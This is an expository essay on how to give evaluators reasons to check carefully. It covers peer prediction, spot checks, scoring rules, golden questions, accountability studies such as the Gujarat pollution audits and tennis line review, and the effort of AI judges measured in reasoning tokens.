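Trusted checkers are scarce, so economists and computer scientists have looked for ways to do without them. One is peer prediction, which pays evaluators based on how their reports relate to other evaluators' reports. In the simplest version, two students each grade the same essay pass or fail, and each earns £1 if their grades agree.

Suppose two students grade the same essays and each earns £1 whenever they agree. Half the essays deserve to pass, and a careful student is right 80% of the time. Two careful students agree on 68% of essays, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. A student who guesses agrees with a careful partner only 50% of the time. If one student reads carefully, the other therefore earns an average of £0.18 more per essay by reading carefully than by guessing, and has a reason to do so if reading costs less than that. But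 if both pass every essay without reading it, they always agree and earn £1 each time.

Later schemes correct for this by subtracting the rate at which two students agree when grading *different* essays. Students who pass everything agree just as often on different essays, so they earn nothing. But the correction fails if both students can see a cue that takes no effort to notice, such as an essay's length. In the last row of the table, both students pass the longer half of the essays, even though length has nothing to do with quality.

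| What both students do | Agree on the same essay | Agree on different essays | Simple payment | Corrected payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read carefully | 68% | 50% | £0.68 | £0.18 |
| Pass everything | 100% | 100% | £1.00 | £0 |
| Pass the longer half | 100% | 50% | £1.00 | £0.50 |

Judging by length earns almost three times as much as reading, even before subtracting the effort of reading. Labelers who always chose the longer of two chatbot answers would profit in the same way.

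In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove that no scheme can rule this out if it relies only on evaluators' reports and works without knowing in advance how likely each observation is. No such scheme can distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about length, and for each one there are situations in which everyone earns more by reporting the cue than by doing the work.

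It's less clear how often people would take advantage of this. According to Gao and colleagues, participants in several peer prediction experiments reported honestly, but those in another settled on uninformative answers. Students using CrowdGrader needed no elaborate plan to do so, because giving top grades was the obvious shortcut and they could see others taking it.

### Why peer prediction can increase the number of checks

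An employer with a few trusted grades could use them to check some verdicts and use peer prediction to pay for the rest. Gao and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of peer-prediction schemes, this needs at least as many checks as paying a fixed amount for every unchecked verdict.

Suppose that reading an essay costs a student £0.25. When staff check an essay, a student who graded it earns £10 for matching the staff grade, which is always correct. Students grade correctly 80% of the time if they read the essay and 50% of the time if they go by its length. If they get a fixed payment for each unchecked essay, staff need to check 0.25 / (0.3 × 10) ≈ 8% of essays to make reading worthwhile. With the corrected agreement payment instead, students who both go by length earn £0.32 more per unchecked essay than students who both read, so staff must check 17% of essays before reading pays better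 for the pair. Even then, a student whose partner goes by length would lose all their agreement payments by switching to reading, so staff would have to check 21% to make switching worthwhile.

A worked example from de Alfaro and colleagues shows the same effect. Spending five minutes on a review lowers a student's final grade by 0.0625 points, because the time could have gone into homework. Giving a grade that is one point off lowers it by 0.25 points if staff check the review. CrowdGrader compares unchecked reviews with those of other students. To stop students from all giving the same wrong grade, staff must check with a probability of at least √(0.0625 / 0.25) = 50%. If unchecked students got full credit instead, 0.0625 / 0.25 = 25% would be enough.

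Both figures are probably too low. The example compares the effort of one review with the whole review grade, but a student has to do five reviews to earn that grade. The effort of five reviews is equivalent to 0.31 points, which is more than the 0.25 at stake, so no amount of checking would make it worthwhile to avoid errors that small.

The proof by Gao and colleagues assumes that all evaluators can see the same cue without effort, and that each chooses one strategy and applies it to every case. It also assumes that the employer wants honest work to earn everyone the highest reward, not just to be one of several stable outcomes. Finally, it assumes that rewards such as grades or points cost the employer nothing, so only the number of checks matters, and that the chance of a check doesn't depend on the verdict. If evaluators are strangers who can't guess which shortcut the others would take,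 an employer might accept a weaker guarantee, and peer prediction might then work with few checks or none.

Other designs use trusted grades to anchor peer comparisons. De Alfaro and colleagues propose arranging students in a hierarchy. Each student at the top grades one submission that staff also grade, each student on the next level grades one that a student above them also grades, and so on down. The system scores students against the person above them. Students at the top have a reason to be accurate because staff check them, so those below do too. The staff's work doesn't grow with the class. But a careless student near the top could lower the marks of careful students below them. Gao and colleagues accept that honest grading is the only stable outcome under this design, and point out that it requires students to know which level they are on.

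Zarkoob and colleagues discuss two later replies. Liu and Chen (2018) designed a peer-prediction scheme in which honest work earns the highest reward whatever strategy the others use, as long as each person uses one strategy for all their tasks. Goel and Faltings (2019) got a similar guarantee by testing a small group on tasks with known answers and using that group's other reports to judge everyone else. Both schemes need many tasks per person. Zarkoob and colleagues doubt that people stick to one strategy, since a student can decide for each essay whether to read it.

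Comparisons between the two approaches also depend on how performance is measured. In *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024), Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that three existing measures could give contradictory results. They showed that two of them are the same in certain contexts, explained why the third differs, and proposed rating each peer-prediction scheme by how much spot-checking it is equivalent to. This rating is more useful to an employer, who can compare it directly with the cost of checking. The 2016 result is therefore a good reason not to assume that peer prediction reduces the number of checks needed, but it doesn't rule that out.

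### Aiming the checks

Zarkoob and colleagues show that employers can also manage with fewer checks if the chance of a check depends on the evaluator's verdict, and that this can work where a uniform rate can't. In the example with 10% faulty cases, no uniform rate made care worthwhile for the evaluator. In their model, the company can make it worthwhile by checking 36% of rejections and 8% of approvals, or about 13% of all verdicts.

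Checking rejections more often makes sense even when a careless evaluator would approve everything, because evaluators in this model earn money only when a check confirms their verdict. Someone who approves everything is rarely checked and so has few chances to earn. Rejecting everything leads to many more checks, but the evaluator usually fails them.

If unchecked evaluators instead get full pay and a failed check costs them £10, the rates swap. The company must check 36% of approvals and 8% of rejections, or 31% of all verdicts, because most verdicts are approvals. In Mechanical TA, students likewise get full marks unless someone checks them, and the assistants concentrate their checks on high grades. Checking approvals also catches missed faults, a benefit the model leaves out. A company overseeing a dangerous system might prefer the second scheme for that reason, although it takes more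 than twice as many checks.

The best scheme in the model sometimes makes only partial use of a trusted grade. Suppose one student gives an essay a failing grade, another passes it, and an assistant regrades it to check the student who failed it. Using the same grade to reward the student who passed it would take no extra grading, but it would give students who pass everything more chances to earn. The assistants would then have to do more checks elsewhere to make careful work the better choice.

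These results apply only to verdicts with two options, and the designer has to know how common faults are and how often evaluators and checkers err. A company could estimate those figures from past checks. It could also aim checks at particular people. *Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown, 2024) describes a newer version of the system that estimates how well each student grades and uses the estimates to direct the assistants' checks.

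### Scoring rules that reward reading

When verdicts are marks on a scale, how much employers have to check also depends on how they pay for near misses. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, study this for proper scoring rules, under which people earn the most on average by reporting what they believe. Many proper rules encourage honesty but give people little reason to find anything out. Li and colleagues look for the rule that creates the largest gap in expected pay between someone who has done the work and someone who hasn't, while keeping payments within fixed limits.

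Suppose staff would give half the essays 40% and the other half 60%. A common rule pays a student grader the maximum multiplied by 1 minus the squared error. A student who writes 50% on every essay without reading is always off by 0.1 and gets 99% of the maximum, while one who reads and gets every mark right gets 100%. If the maximum is £10 per essay, reading earns an extra £0.10. If reading an essay costs the student £0.25 in effort, it isn't worth doing even when staff check every essay.

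Under the best rule, students in effect bet on whether the staff's mark will be above or below average. In this example, a bet on "above" pays the staff's mark as a share of the £10, and a bet on "below" pays the rest. Students who read the essay always bet correctly and earn £6, while those who don't earn £5 on average, however they bet. Reading now earns a student £1 more, so staff need to check only one essay in four. Li and colleagues call this a V-shaped rule, because expected pay is lowest for a student who expects an average mark and rises on either side. Mixing in a little of the common rule gives students a reason to report the exact mark.

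Graders often have to judge several things at once, such as an essay's argument, evidence and style. If staff score student graders on every criterion and average the results, the students can have little reason to read carefully. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no criteria, each equally likely to go either way, and careful reading gives a student a one in ten chance of being certain about each. The student has to guess the rest, so reading raises the expected average score only from 50% to 55%. If students can choose, after reading, the one criterion on which staff will score them, they have a 65% chance of being certain about at least one. Their expected score then rises to 83%, so the gain from reading is more than six times as large.

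Under this rule, a student might stop reading after settling one criterion. The model avoids this problem by assuming that students do either all the work or none. Li and colleagues describe a later extension in which graders who can divide their effort must get several criteria right instead of one.

### Checking labelers who may legitimately disagree

An expert can regrade an essay, but an expert who disagrees with a labeler about which chatbot answer is better may have different tastes. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A. A careful labeler and an expert, each with a 60% chance of preferring A, would agree only 52% of the time, while a labeler who flips a coin would agree with the expert 50% of the time. A company would need about 5,000 checks to tell these two labelers apart reliably. If 95% of people prefer A, the careful labeler would agree with the expert about 90% of the time, and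 a handful of checks may be enough.

Most real datasets mix clear and close pairs. Liu and colleagues modeled labelers as either judging carefully or flipping a coin. Using four datasets, they estimated how many labels even an ideal expert would have to check to distinguish a labeler who is always careful from one who is careful on, for example, 80% or 90% of pairs. On the three datasets with many close pairs, this took 100 to 500 checks. If a labeler produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert doing that many checks every week might as well do much of the labeling.

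Liu and colleagues propose comparing labelers with themselves instead, by showing them some pairs twice. In their model, if a fully careful labeler gives the same answer both times on 95% of repeated pairs, one who is careful on 80% of pairs and guesses on the rest does so on 86%, and one who always guesses does so on 50%. These rates don't depend on whether other people agree with the labeler, so the method has the greatest advantage on close pairs. It also needs no expert, though the company has to pay for the repeated labels.

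However, the method assumes that careless labelers answer at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent without reading either one. Gao and colleagues found the same weakness in peer prediction; here, the labeler's own earlier answers take the place of a peer's. Reversing the order of the answers would catch people who always click on the left, but not those who go by length. To catch them, a company could add some pairs in which the longer answer is plainly worse.

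### Bonus contracts and golden questions

Once a company can test how careful its labelers are, it must decide how to pay them for that care. Liu and colleagues compare two contracts. A binary contract pays a base salary, plus a fixed bonus if the labeler passes the test. A linear contract pays in proportion to the share of checks a labeler passes. The researchers compare both with an ideal case in which the company can see exactly how careful each labeler is.

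If labelers cared only about their average pay, a single check with the right reward would be enough to reach the ideal, much as one check in eight was enough at £10. But most people dislike unpredictable pay, so a company has to compensate them for it. More checks make the result depend less on luck. With *n* checks, the shortfall from the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* under the linear contract, but only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) under the binary one. Going from 25 checks to 100 would therefore cut the shortfall to about 25% of its original size under the linear contract and about 42% under the binary one.

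The binary contract improves more slowly because labelers respond to the test. As the test becomes more precise, they can reduce their effort until they are just far enough above the pass mark to feel fairly safe, so some risk of missing the bonus remains. The linear contract has no pass mark to aim for, but a pass mark lets the company set a definite standard, as Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*.

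That second paper applies the binary contract to planted items. It recommends golden questions that have a clear answer and look like the rest of the work, and suggests using "a few tens or up to a hundred" of them. So many may be necessary because a labeler who is often careless can pass a short test by luck. Suppose labelers get every golden question right when careful and flip a coin otherwise, and the pass mark is 85%. Someone who is careful only half the time has a 23% chance of passing a test of 20 questions, but about a 1% chance of passing one of 100.

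To find suitable questions with little effort, the researchers used a reward model to pick the pairs on which it was most confident. On most of six preference datasets, the model agreed with more than 90% of the recorded preferences for the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident. A human expert can then review the selection. But this method favors pairs that AI can easily judge, so it would do little to catch labelers who let an AI answer for them.

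The researchers tested golden questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person had to choose the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were tests, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the tests were ordinary-looking pairs with a clear answer. For the other 45, the same two pairs included an instruction to select a particular response.

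| Type of test | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed both tests | Accuracy, failed at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary-looking golden question | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The golden questions separated good labelers from poor ones somewhat better, with a gap of 11 points instead of 7. But the experiment was small, and both gaps are less than one of the seven pairs. With only two tests, someone who clicked at random had a one in four chance of the bonus. One of the instructions also told people to select a response that explained how to hurt an ex-partner's feelings. A careful person who stuck to the main task and chose the safer answer would have failed that test, which could have narrowed the gap for explicit instructions.

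Passing a golden question required the same judgment as labeling the other pairs, so the larger gap may partly reflect skill. All the pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment didn't test the close calls that make preference labels hard to check.

Everyone in the experiment could earn the bonus, so the results show which questions identify good labelers but not whether the contract makes anyone more careful. To test that, researchers would have to give all labelers the same hidden golden questions, offer the bonus to a random half, and pay the other half the same average amount regardless of their answers.

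## Making evaluators answerable and raising the stakes

Besides responding to bonuses, evaluators may fear losing future work, having a mistake exposed in public, or having to explain a careless verdict. Each of these adds to *R*, the term in the effort inequality for what the evaluator personally gains from being right when checked. Some of the best evidence that such pressures change professionals' verdicts comes from pollution audits in India.

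### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator, which can fine or close the factories. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, so auditors with a reputation for leniency get more work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, less than the measurements usually cost, and that auditors had apparently made up some of their readings.

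The auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particles in smoke. When engineering colleges repeated the measurements, 59% of the readings were over the limit. The auditors had placed 73% of their readings just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. If the auditors had only been guessing, they would also have reported some clean factories as over the limit. Their errors mostly favored the factories, so they were pleasing their clients as well as saving effort.

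Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years. It had four parts.

| Part | What changed for the auditor | Evidence of a separate effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment | The factory could no longer choose its auditor | None |
| Central payment | A common fund paid 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the auditor reported | None |
| Back-checks | Colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning | Tentative: after a recent back-check, auditors reported more accurately at factories outside the new system |
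| Accuracy pay, in the second year only | 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 52,500 for the rest | Reported pollution jumped when this pay began |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining. Factories responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest factories.

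The first three parts began together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who needs the factory's business next year has a reason to be lenient even if someone might repeat the readings. Higher pay does little if nobody checks the work and the factory can offer a bribe.

Accuracy pay started a year later, so the timing provides some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling, probably because the factories were becoming cleaner. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to this trend, with no similar jump at the other factories. But the researchers did not assign accuracy pay to auditors randomly. They also showed auditors how accurate their first-year readings had been, to explain the new formula, and this feedback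 could have caused some of the jump.

The bonus seems too small to have been the auditors' only motive. The most accurate auditors earned 17,500 rupees more per audit than the least accurate, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that doing the measurements properly cost about 26,000. Auditors who cared only about that year's fee would still have gained by making up the readings. Those who did the work probably also feared losing their place in the scheme or their license, or preferred to be honest once they no longer lost clients for it.

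A company that chooses and pays outside evaluators to judge its AI system gives them a similar reason to be lenient. Checking more of their verdicts might achieve little if the company can still replace evaluators whose findings it dislikes.

### Samples that laboratories recognized

The colleges did not announce their visits, so the auditors could not save their best work for the readings that someone would repeat. Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985) showed why this matters by studying 13 US laboratories that tested urine for drugs. The laboratories knew that some samples were tests. Other samples, whose contents the researchers also knew, came through treatment clinics disguised as patients' samples.

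The laboratories did much better on the declared samples. Some missed most of the disguised samples that contained certain drugs. Lack of skill can't explain the difference, because the same laboratories did well when they knew they were being tested. They probably took more care with the declared samples. They may also have wanted stronger evidence before reporting that a real patient had taken a drug, which would lead them to miss more drugs even if they worked just as hard.

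Declared tests therefore show how well evaluators can work, and disguised tests show how well they usually work. An employer needs both, because training can help evaluators who fail the declared tests but may do little for those who fail only the disguised ones.

### Tennis umpires under electronic review

In 2006, professional tennis tournaments began letting players challenge line calls. A camera system called Hawk-Eye reconstructs where the ball landed, and a large screen shows the crowd whether the umpires were right. This might have made umpires less attentive if they expected the cameras to correct them, or more attentive if they feared public embarrassment.

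*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 men's tennis matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played afterwards. Hawk-Eye had already recorded where the balls landed in the earlier matches, so the researchers could identify the umpires' mistakes in both periods. The table shows mistakes per 100 balls that landed within 100 mm of a line.

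| Mistake | Before review | Umpires' first calls under review | Left after successful challenges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball was out, umpires called it in | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Ball was in, umpires called it out | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

The shift was clearest for the closest balls. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the matches, wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. Wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it. The umpires seem to have started requiring more evidence before calling a ball out.

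The reason may be that the two mistakes have different consequences. Reversing a wrong "in" call usually settles who won the point, but a wrong "out" call stops play, so the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may argue. Umpires who wanted only to avoid reversals should have shifted toward calling balls out, because challenges corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls and only 22% of wrong "out" calls.

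Umpires also adjusted during matches. After a successful challenge to an "out" call, they called more close balls in, and after one to an "in" call, they called fewer in. The first reaction seems to have been stronger. So a visible correction can make an evaluator avoid one kind of mistake and make more of the other.

It is less clear whether umpires tried harder. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), reported that they made fewer mistakes overall. In the November 2026 revision, the adjusted reduction is 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. Mistakes fell by 2.3 points on shots other than serves, perhaps because these balls are slower and paying attention helps more. On serves within 20 mm of the line, mistakes rose by 7.3 points. Nothing suggests that umpires generally relaxed because the cameras would catch their errors.

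The tournaments adopted review at different times and not at random, so other differences between them could have contributed to the result. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments they had observed both with and without review, the shift between the two kinds of mistake was about a third smaller and no longer statistically significant. They also could not identify individual umpires in their data.

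Such a shift matters when one mistake is much worse than the other. Almog and colleagues calculate that if a wrong "in" call did more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call, the umpires' reaction would make review less valuable than if they had called balls as before. Content reviewers could face a similar imbalance if suspended users can appeal but nobody appeals when a dangerous account is left open. Reviewers may then become less willing to suspend accounts, even though they read each case as carefully as before.

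### When having to explain a verdict helps

Accountability is the expectation of having to explain or answer for a verdict. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews experiments on when accountability reduces biases in judgment, leaves them unchanged or makes them worse. It concludes that accountability works best when people know about it in advance, do not know what their audience thinks, and expect the audience to judge how they reached the verdict rather than the verdict itself.

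Evaluators need to know in advance that they will have to justify their verdicts, because accountability can't improve how they read evidence they have already read. Psych Safety's *Accountability* describes an experiment by Tetlock in which people judged evidence from a murder trial. Having to justify their judgment helped only if they knew about it before seeing the evidence. People who find out later may put their extra effort into defending their first impression.

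If evaluators know what the people they answer to think, the easiest course is to agree. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which advertising agency staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasize the information their audience would find acceptable instead of the most accurate information. Similarly, if a manager tells labelers that the new chatbot is clearly better and then asks them to justify their preferences, many will probably find reasons to prefer it.

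The audience's competence matters too. According to City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, Tetlock found that people think more openly only if they believe the audience is well informed and wants accuracy. He told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that people also need to respect the audience and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. A developer who has approved ten of an agent's actions might hesitate to reject the eleventh if that meant admitting the first ten were a mistake. Someone else could judge the eleventh with no earlier approvals to defend.

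Judging only results can punish careful evaluators for bad luck. A reviewer might examine a command thoroughly, approve it on good evidence and still see it cause damage, while another might approve everything unread for months without any harm resulting. Asking how each of them reached the decision would reveal the difference. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews research on the benefits of judging the process and discusses what that research overlooks. People judged this way may go through the required steps without thinking. The students who inspected circuit boards uncovered most of each image and still missed defects in plain view, so an employer who checked only their procedure would have found nothing wrong.

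These findings may not carry over to workplaces where people want a particular answer. City Ethics points out that Tetlock's experiments did not involve self-interest or strong emotions. The auditors in Gujarat knew what their clients wanted and could lose business by reporting something else. Asking them to explain their readings would probably have changed little while the factories still chose and paid them.

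### Accountability and reliance on automation

People who work with a usually reliable machine may stop checking its output. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored a simulated flight. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right.

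The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.18. In six other cases, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Both groups said they had tried equally hard. Students with the aid still performed better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for those without it.

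Accountability can reduce these errors. In a similar task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some participants that they would have to answer for their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. They had the same instruments as everyone else, so they probably checked them more.

By contrast, making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in *Automation bias*, a flight simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. The researchers did not assign that feeling at random, so careful pilots may simply be more inclined to report it. Pilots may also already feel accountable because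 mistakes in their ordinary work can kill people, in which case an experimenter's instruction would add little. Students in a laboratory have more room to improve, and anonymous labelers might too.

### What higher stakes buy

Raising an evaluator's reward should increase effort, but it improves accuracy only if extra effort leads to better verdicts. Under the formula for rational inattention, an evaluator who is right 80% of the time should be right 94% of the time after the reward doubles. This prediction assumes that the evaluator's errors come only from a lack of attention.

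In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, Enke and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong, such as puzzles with a tempting but incorrect answer. Some students could earn 100 times the usual payment, which was more than a month's income. The larger payment made students spend about 40% longer on the problems, but it improved their accuracy only slightly or not at all.

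Many of these mistakes come from using the wrong method. Suppose a safety filter flags 90% of dangerous commands and 10% of harmless ones, and one command in 100 is dangerous. Only about 8% of flagged commands are dangerous, but many people would guess about 90%. A reviewer who doesn't know how to combine these figures could think for twice as long and still get the wrong answer. In the effort inequality, *g* is close to zero for such a reviewer, and teaching them the method would help more than a larger bonus.

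The students spent more time, so the experiment still shows that people respond to incentives. Higher stakes could improve accuracy much more for a labeler who never opens the document, because that labeler needs no new method to do better. But the result gives reason not to expect the same benefit on problems that people find difficult even when they are trying.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) tested a smaller incentive in work closer to AI oversight. Its 192 participants each questioned GPT-3.5, now a very old model, before answering four difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and an invented language. The researchers told half of them about a possible £6 bonus, on top of about £18 for taking part. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on participants' accuracy or their confidence in the right answer.

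This was a weak test of whether incentives work, because the bonus rewarded right answers only indirectly. Participants would get the bonus if an AI that imitated their way of questioning the model became at least 10 percentage points more accurate on 72 other questions, but nobody earned it. Participants may reasonably have ignored a reward they didn't know how to earn.

Recchia and colleagues' second study rewarded accuracy more directly, but without random assignment. They paid 106 freelancers to spend about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions after seeing an AI's answer. The first wave earned $17.50 per question whether or not they were right, while the second wave earned another $15 for each correct answer. Accuracy was 74% in both waves among freelancers who received no AI-written research advice; among those who did, it was 72% in the first wave and 75% in the second.

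The instructions also changed between waves, and everyone in the second wave had to write down their reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pay. But neither higher pay nor having to give reasons produced an obvious improvement. The AI was right 75% of the time, so the freelancers could have done about as well by accepting every answer without research. When evaluators can't tell a model's good answers from its bad ones, paying them more may only make them spend longer on research.

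### Showing evaluators what their verdicts did

An employer can also try to make the work feel worthwhile by showing evaluators what their verdicts changed or whom they helped. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, October 2026) reports on eight university tutors who spent three months overseeing an AI learning assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week and describe how the assistant should have behaved.

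At first, the tutors' comments had no effect on the assistant, because the lecturer wanted to check them first. After six weeks, seven of the eight tutors were unsure what difference they were making. One described correcting misbehavior as "a dopamine hit". Another complained that the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The tutors had taken the job to help students, and several felt reviewing anonymous conversations had little to do with that.

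In the ninth week, the researchers changed the assistant's instructions to reflect the tutors' comments. They also let tutors choose which conversations to review, discuss them with one another, send messages to students and receive comments on their own feedback. The tutors liked several of these changes, and all but one reported feeling more competent at the work. All eight still raised doubts about whether their feedback mattered. A single update was not enough to show them an ongoing connection between their comments and the assistant's behavior, and the students could not reply to their messages.

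A better interface can only display consequences that exist. If a company collects verdicts and never acts on them, a more attractive screen may at most persuade evaluators for a while that their verdicts matter. The company would have to let the verdicts change the system and report those changes regularly.

The study measured how tutors experienced the work, not how much effort they made or how many of the assistant's mistakes they found. It also had no comparison group, and tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks. To test the effect on effort, a university could show half its tutors each week what their comments had changed, then compare how many planted mistakes the two groups caught.

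It would matter which results evaluators saw. As in searches for rare targets, frequent reports that approvals were right could teach evaluators to expect no faults. Seeing only stories about people harmed by missed faults could make them expect more, much as a reversed call changed the umpires' next decisions. Meeting a user who lost an account by mistake could make a reviewer more lenient without making them more careful. A fairer report would cover wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections in proportion to how often each happens.

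Evaluators also can't learn the right verdict from visible results. The tutors noticed they sometimes criticized the assistant for something in one conversation and for the opposite in another. They wanted a common standard, which only the people in charge of the assistant could set. Without one, tutors could work harder and still give inconsistent advice.

### Defensive verdicts

Evaluators who answer for their mistakes may choose the verdict that is easiest to defend. A company that considers a missed fault four times as bad as a false alarm wants its reviewers to apply the 20% threshold from earlier. A reviewer who expects 19 times as much blame for a missed fault as for a false alarm will apply a 5% threshold and reject many sound cases that the company would want to approve. More careful reading would not correct this, because the reviewer is responding sensibly to how the company assigns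 blame.

Evaluators can also be biased toward approval. An auditor who must defend every adverse finding to an angry client, but never a clean report, has a reason to report no problems. Hall (2015) reviews research on accountability at work and lists flawed performance evaluations and wasted resources among accountability's possible harms. Employers can reduce the bias by asking evaluators to explain a random sample of both approvals and rejections, rather than only the verdicts that draw complaints.

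### Resentment of monitoring

Monitoring can also weaken the motivation evaluators already have. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) had people play a game in which a worker decided how many points to give up for an employer, who received two points for each one given up. Before the worker chose, the employer could either require a minimum contribution or leave the choice free.

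Most workers gave less when the employer imposed a minimum, and many of them saw it as a sign of distrust. The minimum still prevented the most selfish workers from giving nothing, so whether it benefited the employer depended on how strict it was and how generous the workers would otherwise have been.

In the effort inequality, monitoring raises *p* but may lower *m*, the satisfaction of careful work. In the earlier labeler example, a 5% chance of a check added £0.10 to the value of care. If the checks also made labelers feel distrusted and reduced their satisfaction by £0.15 per verdict, they would have less reason to be careful than before. The risk is greatest for people who were already working well. Many of the auditors in Gujarat had been reporting false readings, so they had much less goodwill to lose, and a system that included monitoring made them much more honest.

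People may resent a spot check less than Falk and Kosfeld's minimum, because a check only reveals what workers did, while the minimum restricted what they could do. How employers use checks probably matters too. One tutor overseeing the learning assistant valued comments on the feedback they had given and wanted them sooner and more often. The researchers meant the comments to help tutors master the work, and several tutors found the goal of that work unclear.

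### Blame without the power to act

Accountability can't motivate better work if the evaluator has no way to do it. In their earlier study of AI grading, Faas and colleagues describe four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers must be able to intervene, know enough to recognize a problem, be in control of their own actions, and intend to do the job properly. Making people answerable mainly strengthens their intention, and doesn't give them time, information or authority.

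Threatening to discipline a reviewer who has 15 seconds per case can't make them thorough. In the inequality, *g* is close to zero when the evidence is hidden or there is no time to read it, so even a severe penalty gives the reviewer no reason to look more closely. It does give them a reason to reject everything, if they can, or to quit. If someone else can overrule them, they may take the blame for an outcome they tried to prevent.

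An employer that wants evaluators to answer for their verdicts could record what each evaluator could see, how long they had, and whether anyone changed the verdict afterwards. These records would help the employer distinguish an evaluator who ignored a warning from one who never received it, or who passed it on to a manager who did nothing.

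## AI judges that are told what their verdict will do

An AI judge doesn't have to keep clients or finish a working day, but a company can tell it in its instructions what a low score will lead to. Researchers have begun to test whether this information changes the judge's verdicts, but they have hardly looked at whether it changes how carefully the judge checks.

### What effort means for a model

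An AI judge's effort is easier to record than a person's. Software can count the tokens (words or parts of words) the model writes as reasoning before its verdict, and log the files it opens and the tests it runs.

According to *Exstill* (2026), which describes a processor for language models, OpenAI's reasoning models accept effort settings from none to max, and the company bills the reasoning as output. But the setting is only a rough guide to how much a model reasons. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, models at the medium setting averaged 590 to 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, or 7% to 20% of their allowance. Counting the tokens a judge used is therefore a better measure of its effort.

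Extra reasoning improves some judges' verdicts but not others'. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), raising Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 2,400 reasoning tokens to 10,400 changed ten of its 200 verdicts, but its agreement with the reference grades stayed at 84%. In the same study, raising GPT-OSS-120B from minimal to very high effort increased agreement from 72% to 84%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested a judge on finding omissions in clinical notes. With identical instructions, its score on matched pairs of notes rose from 0.546 without reasoning to 0.669 with it. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) also found a benefit in small models. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found the largest gains in subjects that need a lot of reasoning, and less room for improvement in larger models.

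A judge can also neglect evidence it already has. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gave judges documents and a short record about them. When the record had a gap, judges missed faults that they had caught from the documents alone. Warning them that the record was incomplete, or giving it less authority, led Gemini and GPT-5.5 to catch most or all of those faults again. Claude recovered seven of the eight it had lost, though that could be chance, and Gemma barely changed. False alarms also returned for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude. These three had probably gone back to the documents, much as a human checker looks harder when a partner seems unreliable, but the evidence for this is their verdicts, not a log of what they consulted.

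### Why the human account may not apply

A model doesn't bear the burden of extra care (*c* in the effort inequality). The customer pays for the tokens and waits for the answer, and nobody gives the model a bonus or dismisses it afterwards. There is therefore no obvious reason for its effort to depend on whether the verdict matters.

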